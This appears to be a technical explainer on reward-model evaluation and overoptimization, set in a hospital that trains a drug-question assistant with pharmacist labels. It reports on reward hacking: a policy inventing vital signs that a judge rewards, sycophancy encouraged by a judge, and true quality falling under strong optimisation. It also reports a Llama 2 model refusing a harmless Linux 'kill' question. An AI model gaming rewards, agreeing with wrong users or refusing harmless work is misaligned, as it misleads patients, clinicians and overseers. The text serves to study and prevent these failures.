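Only about 71 of the 71,000 ordinary labels would go to bad outputs, and some of those would be repeats. On average, about 49 of the 100 bad outputs would have no label, and with 95% probability at least 12 would have none. If the judge gives even those 12 a reward of 1 where the target gives −1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, at least 73% of the trained policy's outputs will be bad.

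Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope's label count optimal because it grows with $K$ at the same rate as their lower bound for any distribution. That lower bound is only about 71 labels here, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs far fewer than 1,540.

Assuming that a label corrects only one output also overstates how many labels a real judge needs. A rubric that penalises invented doses would correct all 100 outputs after a single example. To have a 95% chance of producing that example, the current policy would still need about 3,000 draws, while the envelope would need at most five. The envelope's relative advantage is therefore even larger, but both methods need fewer labels to find the error than they would if each label corrected only one output.

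### Clinical notes and sycophantic answers

In the clinical experiment, a small language model wrote notes from recorded consultations and a larger one judged how complete they were. In one consultation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other invented values. The judge gave the note full marks, while GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for the physicians, rated it 0.5 out of 1.

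Correcting the judge with eight envelope notes kept training from encouraging such inventions. After 128 training steps, mean quality was 0.658, compared with 0.563 when the eight notes came from the untrained model. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.05 to 0.15. The untrained model's own notes had a mean quality of 0.651, so envelope sampling mainly prevented training from lowering quality.

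A simpler method worked about as well. The researchers also labelled notes drawn directly from $\tilde\pi$, without accepting rare ones more often. These are the results after 64 training steps, over three runs:

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with at least three invented vital signs, out of 192 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29 | 0.589 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 1 | 0.680 |
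| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 |

The last two methods selected 17 of the same 24 notes, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them well.

The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 58 trivia questions, choosing each time between the correct answer and a wrong one the user had suggested. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and training on the judge with $\beta=0.25$ would raise this to 37.7%. The error rate would still be 33.5% after 256 labels on the model's own answers, compared with 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

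Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the policy trained on the judge, and more than 14,000 from the original model. These counts include repeats, which an expert wouldn't have to label again. With 58 different answers labelled, the error rate was 19.4% for the envelope's answers and 36.9% for the original model's, a smaller but still large difference. Exact repeats are rare among long medical answers, so nearly every draw would need a new label.

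Drawing directly from $\tilde\pi$ fails when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, $\tilde\pi$ nearly always produced the most overrated one, and labels on its outputs corrected only that error. Envelope labels covered all four. They can also reveal good answers that the judge underrates, which $\tilde\pi$ learns to avoid. But the envelope doesn't distinguish harmless rare answers from harmful ones, so it needs more labels when many are harmless.

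### Whether the target is close to the judge

The envelope's guarantee assumes that both the target reward and the corrected reward lie within the chosen distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this. A few labels can show that the judge is usually close to the experts, but not that it is close on unlabelled answers.

When scores have fixed limits, developers can satisfy the assumption by choosing a large enough set of rewards. In the clinical experiment, the judge and the reference both gave scores between 0 and 1, so their difference had a standard deviation of at most 1 and a range of at most 2. The researchers used $M=1$ and an $S$ of at least 2, so their set included every possible target score. But the bound on the regret may be too loose to be useful with a set this large. The researchers chose $S$ for each consultation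 so that the sampler would accept about 80% of the notes, rather than basing it on an estimate of the judge's errors. The theory therefore suggests where to look for errors, and the evidence that this works comes from the experiments.

Neither experiment used specialists' labels. Five of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes, and the first two did the work as interns there. Independent researchers should repeat the clinical experiment with physicians.

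### Repairing a proxy reward with comparisons

Envelope sampling assumes that experts score individual answers, but the hospital's pharmacists compare pairs. Two answers with invented doses would make a poor pair, because the pharmacist's choice wouldn't show that both are dangerous. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) solves this by comparing an optimised policy with a reference policy.

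Their method, preference-based reward repair, starts from a proxy reward that a person wrote and adds a learned correction $g$. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's, and refit $g$ to all the preferences so far. The loss includes two extra penalties. One keeps the correction small where the proxy ranked a pair correctly. The other applies where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, which suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still learn other kinds of correction.

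The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires noise-free preferences of a particular kind, comparisons between all the behaviours of the two policies, and a correction that agrees with every comparison. A separate regret bound covers a version with extra exploration, which the researchers didn't test.

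The experiments covered four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars in traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. A program generated noisy preferences from the true reward. Within the budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative that learned from preferences. One alternative also corrected the proxy but compared only behaviours from the optimised policy. Even with the new loss, it did worse than the method in every task except traffic. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the policy worse.

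The hospital group can easily copy how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose pairs. For each question, it can pair an answer from the judge-trained policy with one from the current policy. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test language models or human labellers.

### Dividing the next 200 labels

The group already has 400 ordinary training pairs, so another 200 like them would add little. It could use 50 labels on flagged interaction questions, where the pilot found a large bias, and 100 on pairs that compare an answer from the judge-trained policy with a current one. If a fault occurs in at least 3% of the judge-trained policy's answers, a sample of 100 has at least a 95% chance of including it.

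The group should keep the last 50 labels until it has corrected the judge and trained a new policy, because once the most overrated error is removed, the new policy may start making the next most overrated one. It should also exclude labels on answers from judge-trained policies from any estimate of average bias, because reweighting them would require the same unstable probability ratios as DDPO.

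## Testing the reward model against the target criterion

The hospital group has to check the reward model against the pharmacists' judgment before relying on it. It can measure accuracy on the 200 held-out pairs, both overall and by type of question. Pharmacists can then read the answers that the reward model scores highest among many candidates, and finally judge answers from a policy trained on its scores. The later tests take more work, but they reveal faults that the earlier ones miss.

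### Keeping the surrogate out of the grading

The labels in all of these tests have to come from pharmacists. In the pilot, the AI judge disagreed with the pharmacists on 88 of 400 pairs, or 22%. Suppose one reward model copies the judge perfectly and another copies the pharmacists perfectly. Against the judge's labels, the first scores 100% and the second scores 78%, so a group that used those labels for testing would pick the wrong model. Its reward model's score would also fall whenever the group corrected one of the judge's errors.

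A different AI judge is only a partial solution, because judges can share biases, especially if one learned from the other's output.

Many of the experiments below use a large reward model as the ground truth, since nobody could afford millions of human labels. That is reasonable for studying how a proxy departs from its target, because these experiments define the large model's judgment as the target. The hospital group's target is pharmacists' judgment, so the group can't use a reward model as its ground truth.

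### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Suppose the reward model orders 140 of the 200 held-out pairs as the pharmacists did. Its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}$, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval is about 64% to 76%.

To compare two reward models, the group should run both on the same pairs. Only the pairs that exactly one model gets right then matter. If these make up a fraction $q$ of all pairs and the true difference in accuracy is $\delta$, the number of pairs needed is about

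$$k=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For two models that differ in correctness on 15% of pairs, finding a 3-point difference takes about 1,300 pairs. That is more than the pharmacists have labelled in total.

With 200 pairs, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 30. For the result to be significant, one model would have to be right on at least 21 of these, which would put it 6 percentage points ahead in accuracy. An 80% chance of a significant result would require a true difference of about 7.5 points.

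The group can still conclude that a model with 70% accuracy is clearly better than guessing. If a cheaper model is right on half of the 30 pairs and the current model is right on the other half, the cheaper model's true accuracy is probably no more than about 5 points lower, so switching may be justified. But if two models are 3 points apart, the group should choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

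The group also shouldn't use the held-out pairs to pick the best of many candidates. If ten models are equally good but any two differ in correctness on 15% of pairs, the top scorer will look about 3 points better than it is. The group can instead choose among candidates by cross-validation on its 400 training pairs and test only the winner on the held-out set.

Noise in the pharmacists' choices limits the model's measured accuracy. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum for reward models of the time at 60–75% and called for research into the true upper bounds. If the limit is 80%, as in the earlier example of a perfect judge, a score of 70% means the model orders about 83% of pairs correctly. To estimate this limit, the group could have a second pharmacist label 50 of the test pairs. Two independent pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time would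 agree on 68% of pairs.

Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight. Errors in 1% of pairs lower a reward model's accuracy by one percentage point, whether the model preferred a response with a dangerous dose or misjudged the tone.

### Accuracy by type of question

The group's invented results look like this:

| Type of question | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
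| Drug interactions | 50 | 28 | 56% (42 to 70) |
| Dosing | 100 | 76 | 76% (68 to 84) |
| Routine questions | 50 | 36 | 72% (60 to 84) |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% (64 to 76) |

The model may be no better than chance on interactions, and the sample is large enough to show that it does worse on them than on dosing, by between 4 and 36 points. Another 150 interaction pairs would narrow the interval for interactions to about ±7 points. The group would then have to weight the three types by how common they are before calculating overall accuracy.

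Public benchmarks show similar differences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7. It scored 95.8 on safety, but only 37.2 on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

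A breakdown only reveals weaknesses in categories that someone thought to define. If the reward model does badly on children's doses, for example, the group won't notice unless it separates them from adults' doses. The test pairs also come from the old policy and usually include few extreme answers.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n selects answers with extreme scores. If the group draws 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer has a 63% chance of being in the top 1% of the policy's answers by score. Of the 400 answers in the held-out pairs, only about four would be in that top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calls this a blind spot in evaluating reward models. It proposes auditing the top percentile of scores separately and using the result to set a limit on $n$.

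Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large the gap can be. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Over all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But when it chose the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain. This measure, called recovery, is

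$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers}-\text{quality of random picks}}.$$

If random picks have an average quality of 0.74, the best answers 0.90 and the judge's picks 0.78, recovery is 25%.

The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. A judge can raise its correlation by giving low scores to all the answers to a hard question, which doesn't help it choose among them. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied.

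Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The hospital's accuracy figures compare answers to the same question, so differences between prompts don't affect them, but easy pairs can still inflate them. When the study added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the judge's accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. Rescaling the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores.

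Asking the judge to choose directly between two answers raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a smaller test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair lowered GPT-5's recovery from 79.8% to 68.6%.

Most of these answers came from several models or system prompts, whereas best-of-n normally draws every answer from one policy. In a pilot with four answers from the same model, recovery was only 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot used just 24 prompts, and another language model supplied the reference scores.

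For its own test, the hospital group can sample 16 answers from its current policy for each of 50 new questions. For each question, a pharmacist compares the answer the reward model scores highest with a random one of the other 15, without knowing which is which. The comparisons take about four hours. If the pharmacist prefers the highest-scoring answer 70% of the time, the margin of error is about ±13 points, so the group could conclude that the reward model helps but not by how much. To find out how much better it would have been to pick the best answer every time, the pharmacist would have to read all 16 answers to each question.

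### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly

In 2023, Lambert and Calandra described a problem they called "objective mismatch." Developers fit the reward model to predict preferences, train the policy to raise the reward, and evaluate the result with other measures. Success at one step does not mathematically guarantee success at the next, but developers often assume that it carries over. One of Lambert and Calandra's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it had learned to avoid anything that sounded violent.

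*RewardBench 2* has since tested part of this argument. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their scores on *RewardBench 2*, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-n performance on general tasks.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy. They used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on their evaluation tasks before training, and decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised it to around 60. But reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different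 prompts. The researchers therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found even weaker links for benchmarks of individual users' preferences, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between three benchmarks and the results of best-of-n or PPO. These values appear to come from ranking only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 would be indistinguishable from zero.

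Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training also needs the reward model to separate the answers that the policy is likely to give. They measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of $r(x,y)$ over the policy's answers to a prompt. The gradient of the expected reward is

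$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt. If every likely answer has nearly the same reward, the first factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the order is perfect. The paper proves that the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

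Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance but also make the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. The researchers therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it mainly separates answers that the policy never gives. For example, it might score gibberish far below any sensible answer, but the careful warfarin answer only 0.1 above the careless one. With $\beta=1$, training would then raise the probability of the careful answer from 20% to only 22%.

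In the main experiment, an existing reward model served as the ground truth. The researchers trained five others on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a copy of the ground truth with the same order but smaller gaps. These are some of the results before policy training:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
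|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The copy with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the ground truth. Across all seven reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of models, since one of the seven was perfectly accurate but designed to train slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the improvement.

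The advantage of a less accurate model may not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it raised that model's scores the most, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much.

The hospital group can measure reward variance without pharmacist labels by scoring 16 answers to each of 100 questions. It should use the result only to choose between reward models with similar accuracy on the pharmacists' labels, because a reward that counts words would also have a high variance.

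### Judging the trained policy

The most direct test compares the new policy's answers with the old policy's. For each question, a pharmacist reads one answer from each policy, in random order and without knowing which policy produced which. If the new policy wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50% to 70%. The group would need about 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

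Like the earlier sample of 100 answers, this test can miss a dangerous fault that occurs in fewer than 3% of answers. A poor result may also be due to an unsuitable learning rate or value of $\beta$ rather than the reward model. The result applies only to the amount of training this policy received.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure in detail how quality changes with the strength of optimisation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxies on these labels, optimised against them, and tracked the true reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit well:

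$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d).$$

The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and $\beta'$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta'=0.3$, the true reward changes as follows:

| $n$ | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
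|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta')$, or about $n=43$. The learned reward keeps rising throughout.

Simple noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, the true reward rises half as much as the learned reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but optimisation can make answers so long that this no longer holds. A surrogate that ranks the most dangerous answer first can also produce the same curve, as the paracetamol example showed.

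In these experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. This suggests that 400 labels alone are probably too few to train a useful reward model, although the result may not apply to models first trained on surrogate data, which these proxies were not. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

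Developers can't avoid overoptimization by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

The 2022 study didn't find a clear formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that has learned from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ can gain no more than

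$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given question. The formula follows from the fact that the highest of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because the comparisons provide no information to guide further optimisation.

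The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the highest true reward that best-of-n reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000 ($R^2 = 0.992$). A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good (0.990), while a fit to $\sqrt M$ was much worse (0.803). The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish quickly, but it hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic formulas.

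If $p=1$, doubling the hospital's 400 comparisons would raise the limit by only 5%. But the group can't use the formula to choose $n$, because nobody knows $p$ for a real problem. With $p=1$, the formula would allow the best of about 2,200 answers, and with $p=0.01$, the best of about 23.

The theory also assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. The 60,000 judge labels describe the judge's preferences, so they don't count towards $M$. In the experiments, each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, whereas the hospital's 400 pairs could cover 400 questions. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they simulated policy training by reweighting a fixed set of answers instead of training any policies.

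### Finding the point to stop

The group therefore has to find the peak by labelling answers at increasing strengths of optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm for best-of-n that uses the learned and true rewards for a sample of answers to calculate the $n$ at which the true reward peaks. Pharmacists who compare pairs don't produce true rewards as numbers, but the group can adapt the idea.

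It draws 64 answers to each of 50 new questions and records the reward model's favourite among the first one, 4, 16 and all 64. Pharmacists then compare the favourites at neighbouring strengths. In about a quarter of cases the favourite stays the same and needs no label, so the whole test takes about 113 comparisons, or nine and a half hours. Invented results might look like this:

| Change in $n$ | Rise in learned reward | Questions with a new favourite | Pharmacists prefer the new favourite |
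|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.0 | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| 4 to 16 | 0.7 | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| 16 to 64 | 0.6 | 38 | 16 (42%) |

The learned reward rises at every step, so it doesn't reveal any problem. The last result has an interval from 26% to 58%, which doesn't prove that $n=64$ is worse than $n=16$. But stronger optimisation is riskier, so the group should require evidence that it helps. The evidence for $n=16$ over $n=4$ is also weak, and a cautious group would label more questions before going beyond $n=4$. If dangerous answers start to appear, the group should stop at a lower strength, even if the win rate is still rising.

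For policy training, the group saves copies of the policy at increasing KL divergences and compares them in the same way. It can't reuse the KL limit from best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The learned reward was more comparable between the two methods, so the group could start by labelling outputs from the copy whose average learned reward matches that of the best $n$.

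If the true reward peaks too early, the group can also use the pharmacists' new labels to improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model each time, would add $\beta' d\log k$ to the true reward. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, so each round would need a full set of labels. The final test needs labels that the group hasn't used to choose a stopping point or retrain the reward model.

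### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model agrees with the judge's held-out labels but often not with the pharmacists' | It has learned the judge's bias | Correct the judge with double-labelled pairs or reduce its weight |
| Accuracy is good overall but near chance on interactions | The surrogate misses or reverses what matters there | Drop the surrogate for interactions and collect more pharmacist labels |
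| Accuracy is low, and pharmacists often disagree with one another | The target labels are noisy | Give pharmacists more time and the reference texts, and collect several labels per pair |
| Accuracy is much higher on training pairs than on held-out ones | The adapter has memorised its labels | Use a smaller adapter or a stronger penalty |
| Two reward models are within 3 points on 200 pairs | The sample is too small to separate them | Keep the simpler one |
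| Accuracy on pairs is good, but the best of 16 is no better than a random answer | The test pairs are too easy, or the highest-scoring answers contain errors | Label high-scoring answers and retrain |
| Best-of-n works, but training hardly changes the policy | The reward variance is low, or $\beta$ is too large | Measure the variance, add pairs of the policy's own answers, then try a smaller $\beta$ |
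| A reward model with a high benchmark score trains a poor policy | Its starting model or prompts differ from the policy's | Repeat its recipe with the policy's own starting model and prompts |
| Answers keep getting longer as the reward rises | The reward model favours length | Pad good answers to measure the effect, then subtract a length term |
| The learned reward rises while the pharmacists' win rate falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the last strength that pharmacists approved, label the new failures and retrain the reward model |
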